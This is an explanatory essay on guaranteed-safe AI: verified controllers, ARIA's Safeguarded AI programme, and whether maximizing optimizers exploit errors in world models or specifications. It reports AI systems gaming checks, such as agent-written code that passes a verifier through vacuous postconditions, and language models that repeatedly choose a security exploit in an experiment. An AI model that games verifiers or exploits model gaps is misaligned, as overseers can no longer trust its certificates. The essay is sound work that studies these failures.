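# Satisficing and randomized controllers in guaranteed-safe AI

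## How a guaranteed-safe controller is specified, checked and deployed

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals that let a developer deploy an AI system only after a check against a mathematical model of the world shows that the system keeps the risk of specified harms below an agreed limit. The system is usually a controller, a rule (often a neural network) that uses observations to choose actions, such as how much power each station on a grid should supply in the next few minutes. Machine-learning researchers call this a policy. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argued that it is not enough to release a dangerous system after running tests and having experts try and fail to break it, because such testing can find faults but gives no firm bound on those that remain. They compared this with bridge-building, where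 about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

A safety proof leaves open how well the controller should do its actual job. There are two views on whether it matters how hard a controller optimizes once a verifier has proved it safe. One is that it doesn't matter, because the proof covers everything the controller can do in the model. The other is that it does, because the proof is only as good as the model and the list of harms, and searching for the highest possible score is a good way to find places where either is wrong. Model exploitation occurs when a search selects a policy because an error in the model or specification makes that policy look good.

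Suppose a diner in an unfamiliar town has only an app's ratings to judge restaurants by. A maximizer goes to the restaurant with the highest rating. A satisficer sets a performance bar, such as four stars, and takes a place that clears it without looking for a better one. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the places where locals ordinarily eat, ranks those places by rating, and picks at random from the top fraction q, perhaps the best tenth. If one restaurant has paid to get the top rating, the maximizer will certainly eat there and the satisficer might, but the quantilizer seldom will, because locals seldom eat there.

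### World model, safety specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some uncertainties can't be given justified probabilities. If the set is convex, it is called a credal set. All its distributions count as possible, and none is assigned a weight. A model can include people in the same way, without predicting what they will do. The modeller lists the ways a person might behave, and the verifier must check the controller against each.

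The safety specification is a function that assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy causes a collision. A verification algorithm, the verifier, computes or estimates this number, and the controller passes if the result is in a permissible range. If the number is the probability of violating the specification, the range is from 0 to ε, where ε is the highest probability allowed. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a controller that fails the specification in the world model.

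In a self-driving car, for example, the world model describes the vehicle, the road, the weather and other road users, based partly on expert knowledge and partly on data. The specification is a ranked set of rules about collisions and lawful driving. Onboard monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If those assumptions fail, the car switches to a backup system that has fewer safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions.

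Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier on separate scales, of which the verifier's is the longest. For world models, level 0 is no model at all, level 1 is a black-box simulator, level 3 is a causal model that domain experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a formal proof that it is a faithful abstraction of physical law. Level 5 also uses no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7. Level 2 is plain language that a black-box AI interprets, level 3 is hand-written rules for a few tractable properties, and level 7, which nobody is close to achieving, encodes everything people might want in every context.

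| Level | Method | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Ad hoc tests; at level 2, a standard set | Rough assurance, comparable across systems from level 2 |
| 3 | Tests with random variation on a template | Wider coverage |
| 4–5 | Automated search for inputs that cause failure; level 5 also looks at internal states | Coverage of more unusual failures |
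| 6–7 | Probabilistic inference that would reach every input in unlimited time; level 7 looks first where failure is likeliest | A guarantee in the limit only |
| 8 | As level 7, with a formula for how much remains uncovered | A guarantee after a finite run |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure | A bound that holds in the model |
| 10 | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read | A bound that people can check themselves |

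Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Proofs of this kind take a lot of work even for simple software, and the hope is that AI will do most of it. Nobody has to trust the AI, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The AI supplies a certificate, which is evidence in a form that a simple program can check. That program can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code.

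The framework puts almost no limit on how hard the controller optimizes. Dalrymple and colleagues describe it as agnostic about how developers produced the core AI system, which may stay uninterpretable as long as it passes verification. The one exception, given in a footnote, is that a specification may not contain an unbounded score, because it should be possible to satisfy the specification completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". A controller required to harm someone less than once in ten thousand runs gains nothing by reducing the risk further once it meets that threshold, whereas one told to make people as safe as possible could never finish. This restraint applies only to the safety specification, so a developer can still train the controller to maximize a separate measure of task success.

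The same paper also gives a reason to worry about that. Formal definitions of harm usually rely on proxies, and a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the proxy (Goodhart's law). The paper concludes that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially when the system using it plans or optimizes strongly. By this reasoning, the quality of specification a project needs depends on how hard its controller searches. That makes the strength of the optimizer part of the safety case, though it falls short of an argument for satisficing.

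### The Open Agency Architecture

The fullest account of how such a controller might be developed, David Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, predates the framework. Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, published it in December 2022 as an early and admittedly rough draft. It separates jobs that an end-to-end neural network mixes together: learning about the world and about what people want, planning with that knowledge, and acting in real time. Dalrymple wanted a system that could end the "acute risk period", the years in which badly built AI could cause a global catastrophe, without causing one itself. Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, explains the proposal more plainly.

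The process starts with modelling and elicitation. AI services called modellers draft a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, and people review it much as programmers review each other's code. Other services, called elicitors, help stakeholders express what they want in the same formal language. Some elicitors instead generate futures that satisfy every written requirement but that people would strongly disapprove of, to expose gaps in the specification before any policy exists.

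The next step is policy search, in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm improves a policy by trial and error inside the world model, using various weightings of the stakeholders' requirements. A verified simulator provides pessimized runs, in which whatever the model leaves undetermined turns out badly for the current policy. Once the policy performs adequately, a model checker (an algorithm that works through the behaviours a model permits) establishes bounds on its performance and safety. AI heuristics may guide the checker, but the design lets them affect only how much computation it uses, not its correctness.

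Several policies may reach this stage. A bargaining solver calculates each policy's value to each stakeholder and selects a Pareto-optimal solution, one in which no stakeholder could gain without another losing. Stakeholders then read reports on the proposed policy and on what is expected to happen without it, and vote in some form on whether to deploy it.

The deployed controller is a high-level policy that does little itself and sets tasks for short-lived narrow policies. Kolly and Segerie give example lifetimes of a week for the high-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones. A narrow policy's reward turns negative after its time is up, so its best option is to shut down in an orderly way. If the outcome is poor, people can delete the high-level policy and repeat the earlier steps.

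Dalrymple rested the plan on four hypotheses:

- **Scientific Sufficiency:** people can train a purely predictive world model that covers the critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period and that humans collectively understand.
- **Deontic Sufficiency:** there is a set of features of possible futures, intelligible to people, such that holding them all near zero is feasible and makes existential safety highly probable.
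- **Model-Checking Feasibility:** it will become possible, soon enough to matter, to train policies whose performance and safety a formally verified checker can bound with high confidence.
- **Time-Bounded Optimization:** developers can put time limits on reinforcement learning so that even high-performing agents avoid locking the world into a state it cannot leave.

Dalrymple was "pretty confident" only of the last hypothesis. He also expected that if any of them were false, people would find out before deployment, and the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems most plausible for model checking, where failure means that no proof is found. It is harder to believe for the first two, since a world model or a list of harms can have a gap that nobody notices. On the second hypothesis, Kolly and Segerie repeat Dalrymple's analogy that a person who understands nothing about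 music can still be sure that their ears are safe below 80 decibels. They add that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky when the system has great influence. On model checking, they report fast progress, from networks of a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022, though for reinforcement-learning agents it worked only in simple environments.

This architecture mostly limits time and scope. Kolly and Segerie list several other limits that Dalrymple would ideally add, such as confining a policy to one part of the environment or requiring several policies to agree. Within those limits, the search can optimize as strongly as possible. Pareto-optimality is itself a maximizing condition, since it rules out any policy that could be replaced by one that is better for one stakeholder and no worse for the rest. The solver uses random numbers from a public, verifiable source,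 but this is not quantilizing, because the numbers are used for the bargaining and the post describes no trusted base distribution for the draw.

In the comments under davidad's post, a reader who had tried to restate the plan in simpler terms suggested that there should be a toy example in which the only policies that pass the check use a new, milder kind of optimization that neither keeps improving nor settles for good enough. By this reader's account, Dalrymple (davidad) agreed that this should be possible and had the demonstration on his list. The report is second-hand, but the idea is substantial. If the set of world models is wide enough, the check itself might limit optimization, without an added performance threshold or randomization.

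### ARIA's gatekeeper and the pivot

Dalrymple took the plan to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. In February 2024, ARIA published the programme's first thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI*, and in March he added a note to the old post calling it largely outdated. The programme had a budget of £59m. Its nearer-term goal was to show in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, that AI with quantitative guarantees could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness.

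Its central idea was the gatekeeper, an AI-assisted workflow that lets a controller act only within verified limits. Copies of a frontier model, fine-tuned for the purpose, help experts and the public to write the world model and the specification, and people audit each change. Another copy becomes the controller, through reinforcement learning that rewards it for being easy to verify. A further one searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate. Deployment follows only on acceptance. The thesis gives a sample specification:

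P( someone suffers harm under the AI controller who would not have suffered it had the AI done nothing ) < 10⁻⁴

The comparison holds all the unknowns fixed between the two cases, so harm that would have happened anyway does not count against the controller. The formula also doesn't measure usefulness. A controller that always did nothing would pass, because its probability of causing harm would be exactly zero. Usefulness therefore requires a separate measure of task success, and the dispute about maximizing is over how to treat that measure.

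The programme leaned towards high performance. Its machine learning area was to produce, in simulation, a learned controller with verified safety bounds and better performance than uncertified rivals. Dalrymple reworked this area in a revised thesis later in 2024, calling for policies with high performance in typical situations and a backup policy that gives up some performance for guarantees in a wider range of situations. Yet his condition for adoption was more modest. He wrote that a safe system has to be an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives, which means a controller has to perform well enough but need not be the best one available.

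The revision also relaxed the standard of proof. The original plan called for sound bounds, level 9 on the scale above. The new text allowed methods from level 7 upwards, including estimates that are certain to be right only in the limit, provided that they incorporate adversarial training. This matters for a controller that maximizes, because after a finite run such an estimate can still be too low for some policies, and a strong search over the policies that pass may select one of them.

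Work on applications had begun by the spring of 2025. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding. One Oxford project, SAGEflex, worked on using reinforcement learning to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Grid operators had not adopted this method because it lacked safety guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes another team that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

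Then ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area. In a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that recent frontier models had each been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the area was meant to develop would soon arrive by default, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant for its main phase. ARIA (2026) reported in April that Dalrymple, after almost three years in charge, had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann, previously its technical specialist. Version 2.0 of the thesis, which Ammann published as *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, confirms that the £18m for machine learning went to tooling: languages for models and specifications, infrastructure for proofs, and interfaces for people to audit them. It adds that the programme also changed because timely international agreement to deploy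 powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely, and that it would try to make society more resilient instead. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The first application is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate in November was a formally verified firewall for links over the open internet between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. The plan still includes controllers, and Ammann lists closed-loop systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. But the programme no longer has a part devoted to training and verifying a high-performing controller, which was the most obvious place to find out whether a maximizing controller behaves worse than a satisficing one under the same certificate.

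In verified software, the strong optimizers are the AI agents that write the code and search for its proofs, and they optimize to pass the proof checker. The software itself, such as a firewall, does not choose among policies to raise a score. Dalrymple considers a proof checker much harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to hold in all cases and tests cover only some. The statement being proved can still be wrong. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. In its current call for proposals, opened on 4 September 2026, ARIA asks teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs of key properties under stated threat models. A separate red team will attack every component after it has passed.

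## When it is safe to maximize under a verified specification

The view that a safety proof makes satisficing and randomization redundant rests on an argument of only a few lines.

### The redundancy argument

Let M be the set of world models that the verifier takes into account, and let w be the true dynamics, meaning the way the environment really responds to the controller. Write ψ(π, m) for the probability that policy π violates the safety specification in model m. Then:

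If ψ(π, m) ≤ ε for every m in M, and w is in M, then ψ(π, w) ≤ ε.

If π passed the check, its real violation probability is at most ε, whatever the developer's reason for picking it. This holds even if π was the highest scorer out of a billion candidates or a saboteur chose it. A developer can therefore discard every policy that fails the check and maximize task success among the rest. A satisficer might happen to choose a policy with a violation probability below ε, but whoever set ε has already accepted that much risk, and the safer policy may do its job less well.

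The logic is valid, so an objection has to target one of five assumptions:

1. The set M contains the true dynamics.
2. Any policy that meets the specification is safe in the sense that people care about.
3. The verifier is sound.
4. The system that runs is the one that the verifier checked.
5. The time horizon and the variables in the model cover the harm.

### What breaks when an assumption fails

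The hardest condition to be sure of is that M contains the true dynamics, partly because the world can respond to a controller in ways that no past data show. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. If every model in M describes how people drove before that change, a car can satisfy the specification in all of them and still crash too often on real roads.

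Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this objection to guaranteed-safe AI. They argue that if the whole class of models is wrong, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic, and that evidence may not correct the error. In one experiment, language models chose repeatedly between an honest action worth 10 points and a security exploit that earned 100 if it worked and lost 100 if it failed. The exploit was worthwhile only if the chance of detection was below 45%. Models whose prompts made them believe that this chance was at most about 10% kept choosing the exploit nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain and they could see the record of their failures. Since the prompts imposed the belief, the result may reflect obedience more than an inability to learn. It also concerns the beliefs of the system that acts, whereas guaranteed-safe AI relies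 on a separate model that people can audit.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model by arguing that the most alarming scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and if that is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This is a reasonable answer when the danger is an AI that steers the world on purpose. It doesn't help when a controller does damage by accident because its developer optimized it in a faulty model, since that can happen even if no one has an accurate model.

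A gap in the specification can cause harm even when the model is perfect. If a power grid's specification counts only blackouts longer than ten minutes, a controller that cuts off one district for nine minutes every evening would pass with a violation probability of zero. Drafting specifications automatically makes such gaps more likely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, reports that formal specifications translated by software from plain language are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. It warns that verifying plans against them risks false assurance.

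An unsound verifier is especially risky when a developer searches through many policies. Suppose the verifier is a statistical test that wrongly accepts an unsafe policy 5% of the time. If a developer submits 1,000 unsafe policies, about 50 will pass, and the developer can then choose the best of those. Testing the model instead of the policies avoids this problem. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses one set of data to estimate how the environment responds in every state to every action. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions.) If those estimates are all within their error margins, a bound on violation probability holds for every policy in the class, including the one that the developer selects with the same data. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a similar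 result for candidates that a developer proposes after seeing how earlier ones did. Statistical evidence can therefore support maximizing if it covers the whole model.

Even a sound proof is of little use if the system that runs differs from the one that was verified. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, and they describe a proposal to extend proofs to the chips and sensors. Xu and colleagues' second criticism of the framework is that it verifies a fixed policy against a fixed model, while a controller that keeps learning after the check gradually becomes one that nobody has checked. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, points out that accurate prediction is not enough for safety, because errors can also enter through a system's observations, its memory or how it carries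 out actions.

Last, the harm may fall outside what the model covers. If verification covers only one day of grid operation, a controller can drain every battery by midnight and cause a blackout the next morning. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all future effects that bear on the specification. They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Shorter periods make verification easier, but more of the consequences then occur after each period ends. The specification can address this by constraining the final state, for example by requiring the batteries to be at least half full at midnight.

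### How the bound weakens when the model is wrong

Nobody expects a model of a power grid to be exactly right, so a developer needs to know how much of the guarantee survives a small error. The usual measure is total variation distance. As *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) defines it, this is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let δ(π) be the total variation distance between the complete runs that policy π produces in reality and those that it produces in the nearest model in M. Breaking the safety specification is one of the events that this distance covers. Its real probability can therefore exceed its probability in that model by at most δ(π):

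ψ(π, w) ≤ ε + δ(π)

If ε is 1% and the gap δ(π) is 0.5%, the real violation probability is at most 1.5%. Lowering ε doesn't reduce the gap, so a policy that provably never violates the specification in the model may still violate it in reality with probability up to δ(π).

Small errors in a model's predictions accumulate over a run. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that if the model's prediction of the next state is off by at most d in total variation, the real and predicted distributions over states overlap by at least (1 − d)^H after H steps. If the state includes a record of whether a violation has occurred, the gap in violation probability is at most 1 − (1 − d)^H. When d is 0.1%, this bound is about 1% after 10 steps and 63% after 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula in a footnote, for a model whose probability of being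 wrong at each step is at most a fixed value.

If the limit d holds in every state and for every action, the redundancy argument still works almost unchanged. The gap is then at most δmax for every policy, so any policy that passes has a real violation probability of at most ε + δmax. A developer who needs ε in reality can verify against the stricter limit ε − δmax, which makes maximizing safe again. This is useful only if δmax is small enough, which is hard to achieve for long runs.

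*RECREG* (2026), a paper on safety filters for learned controllers, requires the error for every state and action to be at most the margin divided by the number of steps. A 1% margin over 1,000 steps therefore allows an error of 0.001% per step. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for how much data would guarantee a given accuracy. By that formula, a toy world with 100 states and 1,000 state-action pairs would need about 40 million samples of each pair to keep a 1% margin over 10 steps with 95% confidence, and about 400 billion over 1,000 steps. Fewer samples might be enough, and a model that engineers derive from physics doesn't have to come from samples. Still, most of the samples would go to situations that a sensible controller never enters.

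Rare events make it harder to guarantee that a proof about a learned model also holds for the true system. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) considers proofs that a controller will eventually reach its goal. Such a proof carries over if the model error multiplied by the largest value in the certificate stays below 1. That value grows with the time it takes to reach the goal. In an example with 100 states, one rare transition pushed the product above 100, although the model error was only 0.01. The proof may still hold for the true system, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, though the theorem no longer guarantees it.

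*SPoRt* (2025) accounts for model error by multiplying the risk instead of adding to it. If no step makes any outcome more than α times as likely in reality as in the model, the violation probability after T steps is at most ε × α^T, where ε is the limit in the model. A risk of zero in the model therefore stays zero in reality. But with α at 1.05, a limit of 1% becomes 1.6% after 10 steps and exceeds 100% after 100 steps. And the bound gives no guarantee if an outcome that is impossible in the model can happen in reality.

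### Why maximizing can pick the policies with the largest gaps

A ceiling that covers every state and action is usually far too pessimistic for a particular policy, since it includes errors in places that the policy never reaches. Zhu and colleagues derive a bound that counts each error only as often as the policy runs into it. They state it for expected reward. For violation probability it becomes:

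δ(π) ≤ the expected sum, over a real run of π, of the model's error at each step

A power grid model might be exact except when a line carries more than its rated load, in which case its prediction is off by 50 percentage points. If a controller overloads a line in one of every 1,000 runs, the model's overall prediction for that controller is off by at most 0.05 points. The error can reach 50 points for a controller that overloads a line in every run, even though both controllers use the same model and may have the same certificate.

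How the developer chooses matters here because a search for high scores can lead to model exploitation. This can happen even if the policy isn't deceptive and nobody knows about the error in the model. *RENEW* (2026) describes the form that reinforcement-learning researchers worry about most, in which a policy trained inside a learned model comes across transitions that the model gets wrong and earns high returns from them that it can't repeat in the real environment. If the error is in the measure of success instead, researchers usually call the exploitation reward hacking.

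Suppose a developer has 1,000 policies for running a power grid, and all of them pass verification with a limit of ε = 1% on the probability of violating the specification. Five of them overload power lines that overheat in reality but, because of an error in the model, stay cool there. Overloading saves money, so these five score highest in the model, but in reality they violate the specification 50% of the time. The other 995 violate it 1% of the time. A maximizer always picks one of the five, so the real risk is 50 times the limit. A random draw from all 1,000 policies would have only a 1 in 200 chance of picking one of them.

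These numbers are made up and depend on the assumption that the five bad policies score highest. If the error had no effect on scores, one of the five would score highest only 0.5% of the time. So is there any reason to expect exploiting policies to score highest?

Verification can itself increase the share of exploiting policies at the top of the ranking. In many tasks, taking more risk improves the score. For example, a grid is cheaper to run with its lines closer to their limits, and a car that leaves smaller gaps arrives sooner. The verifier removes policies that gain their extra score from risks the model represents correctly, but it doesn't remove those that gain it from risks the model misses.

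Searching for the highest score also tends to produce unusual behaviour, for which there is little data. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), a paper on learning from demonstrations, notes that optimizing inside a model is vulnerable to exploitation when the policy visits regions with poor data. In some control systems, engineers can identify the behaviour that widens the gap between the model and the real system. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies controllers trained on a simplified model that omits the inner loop, which carries out the controller's commands. How much safety such a controller loses in the full system depends partly on how abruptly it changes those commands. If a fast response earns a higher score, maximizing will favour abrupt changes.

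The most general result comes from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. It proves that when policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable, except those that give all policies the same value or rank them all correctly. This holds even among near-optimal policies. The paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before the wrong rankings become serious. If the model's error is 0.01% per step and the planner can tolerate misjudging two policies by up to the maximum reward from one step, the safe horizon is about 100 steps.

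That theorem is about scores, so it is weaker evidence against maximizing than it may seem. If the model misranks two safe policies, the developer loses some performance but nobody is harmed. Maximizing is dangerous only if the model also underestimates the risk of the policies it overrates, as in the example of the overloaded lines. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two actions and that the largest possible error can leave the value of every policy exactly right, so the size of an error should not be given too much weight either.

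Strong optimization doesn't always lead to exploitation, either. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a planner that searches for the best actions inside a learned model. When the task was to swing up a two-link pendulum, the planner's predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that this is probably because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so errors have little time to build up. This comparison covers one simple task and measures returns, not safety violations, but the explanation fits the formulas above, in which the gap grows with the number of steps.

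### Which errors milder optimization can reduce

Suppose the grid model is right about overloaded lines but wrong about the weather. Storms bring down lines three times as often as in any model in M, whichever policy runs the grid, and all 1,000 policies actually violate the specification 3% of the time. The maximizer's choice is then as risky as the satisficer's or the quantilizer's, so choosing a policy with a lower score reduces performance without improving safety. The developer needs a better weather model, a stricter ε to leave room for the error, or stronger lines.

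Several failures of the five assumptions are equally harmful whether or not the controller maximizes. An attacker who takes over the hardware can do as much damage in either case. Maximizing also makes no difference when the specification omits a harm that every candidate causes equally, such as a data leak from the household meters they all depend on. But it can make the nine-minute blackouts more likely. If cutting off a district saves money, a maximizer will favor plans that exploit that gap in the specification, just as it favors plans that lead to the overloaded lines.

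Real models will have both kinds of error, and a developer can look for signs of which is larger. One way is to take policies with increasingly high scores in the model and compare their predicted violation rates with those in field trials, or in a simulator that the search never used. If the gap grows with the score, selection is part of the problem, but if it stays flat, weaker optimization won't help. Such trials can reveal a 50% violation rate in a handful of runs, but they are much less useful for harms that should happen less than once in 10,000 runs, the level ARIA's sample specification sets.

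Where a developer knows which parts of the model are unreliable, verification can prevent a policy from exploiting them without any limit on optimization. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this for models based on the laws of physics, where the specification should also require the system to stay within the conditions in which the theory is known to be accurate. Similarly, if the developer of the grid controller trusts the model only for lines within their rated load, the specification can count any overload as a violation. The model matches reality until the first overload, so the probability of an overload or another violation is the same in both. The five exploiting policies now fail the check, and maximizing over the other 995 leaves the real risk at 1%. Adding models in which overloaded lines do overheat would have a similar effect.

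Both remedies require someone to suspect that the model might be wrong about overloaded lines. If nobody does, nothing in the specification excludes the five policies. A random draw from all 1,000 policies makes the developer unlikely to deploy one of the five, even if nobody knows where the error is.

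## How verified systems and optimized controllers have failed

Researchers have been looking for faults in formally verified software for well over a decade, and their findings give some idea of how often a proof rests on a false assumption. Code is far easier to model than a power grid, so if proofs about code have gaps that their developers never suspected, proofs about controllers in the physical world probably have more.

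### Where the faults in verified software were

CompCert is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Its developers proved that most of the translation preserves the code's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that have only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers and ran all the versions. If one compiler's version disagreed with the majority, that compiler had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

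CompCert mistranslated programs too, but not because of an error in its proof. Six of the faults were in the front end, an unverified part that reads the C code. Two more came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. Another program later in the chain rejected the faulty instructions that resulted. The proof was right about the processor described, but the real one was different. A grid model in which overloaded lines stay cool has the same kind of error. There were also a handful of crashes. The middle end of a compiler rearranges code to make it faster, and Csmith found bugs there in every compiler except CompCert, which the team tested for about six years of processor time. These results are old, and partly because of them, CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to more of the front end.

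In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs. The table combines their results with the wrong-code bugs in CompCert.

| System | Verified core | Specification or model | Unverified code around the core | Verification tools |
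|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Most of the bugs in the surrounding code came from wrong assumptions about the network or the disk. Verdi's developers assumed that a server would receive each request in one piece, and the server crashed when a request arrived in two. One of Verdi's eight bugs is harder to classify because it occurred in a function that software had generated from verified code. The function ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered only what the function computes, not how much memory it needs.

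IronFleet's specification didn't require the servers to carry out each request only once. The servers did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection against duplicates by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they interpreted the standard they were proving differently. A user who expected the stricter version would have had a valid proof that didn't guarantee it.

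The worst tool failure was also in IronFleet. If the program that searches for proofs crashed, the build tool misread the output and reported success for any code, even code that asserted a falsehood. This happened in practice because the developers had packaged that program with incompatible libraries. The mistakes were all in auxiliary scripts and error handling, not in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

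Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the servers in agreement, and found none. Of 555 sampled bug reports from four unverified systems in ordinary use, 12 concerned the protocols. The researchers warn against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have far more users. But like the CompCert tests, the study suggests that proofs work well for the parts of a system they cover.

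Their explanation is that a verified component can fail only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or verifier hides it. This is unlikely when the two mistakes are independent. It becomes much more likely when a search tries thousands of candidates and keeps any that pass, because one candidate with the matching mistake is enough.

### AI-written code that passes the verifier

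Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI expect AI to help write specifications as well as proofs. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such proofs establish, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer writes a postcondition, a statement that must be true of a function's result, and the verifier tries to prove that the code always meets it. Without a postcondition, the verifier can still prove that the function finishes and doesn't crash, but it proves nothing general about the result.

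Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method of generating verified code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks with ten attempts at each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs contained any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. On the harder LiveCodeBench v6, the verifier accepted 92.2% of the programs, of which about 11% contained a postcondition and 2.3% had one that referred to the specification.

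The 1.9% figure overstates the problem, since a postcondition can be meaningful without mentioning the separate specification. Many programs had no postcondition because the method's prompt includes a worked example without one, and the model followed it. The result is a strong warning against treating the verifier's acceptance rate as a measure of correctness, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to get around the verifier.

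The team's own system is closer to a search, because an AI agent keeps repairing each component until the verifier accepts it. A pre-launch audit found that about 27% of the components that had passed verification had no postcondition tied to the specification. One component's only requirement was that the result be at least zero, so code that always returned zero passed, much like a controller that stays safe by doing nothing. The repair loop may not be the cause, since a model can write a weak postcondition on its first attempt.

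The team then made the system reject any component that lacked the link. All its verified programs now have it, but 11.48% of them still failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 14.82% failed on another. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires the answer to be at least zero, the function can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification. Some failures may have other causes, such as errors in the tests or in the translation into Rust.

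Other recent studies also describe specifications that fail to rule out errors. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a check that a list's length is at least zero, which is true in both correct and faulty runs. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), AI agents turned descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications, some of which accepted wrong answers. The agents did worse on harder problems and often failed when they repeated a problem they had already solved. These results are a reason to doubt that a power grid could be specified reliably this way.

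A specification can also be wrong because its author has seen the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) looked at cases in which a model wrote a specification for a faulty program and the program then passed verification against it. For all three models, the faulty program had misled the model in over half of these cases (81.82% for GPT-5.5), and in the rest the specification was too weak. Faulty programs passed verification much less often than they failed it. But when a faulty program misleads the model, the protection that Fonseca and colleagues describe is lost, because the specification repeats the error in the code. The Open Agency Architecture partly avoids this by checking the specification before any policy exists.

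These errors are hard to trace when one pipeline generates the specification, the code and the proof, because a failure could come from any of them (*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, 2026).

### Dickson's critique and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification won't give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, because proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where the threats are. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis he cites, software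 accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

He also argued that if it were at all practical to prove that a drone can't crash, somebody would probably have done so by now, because such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

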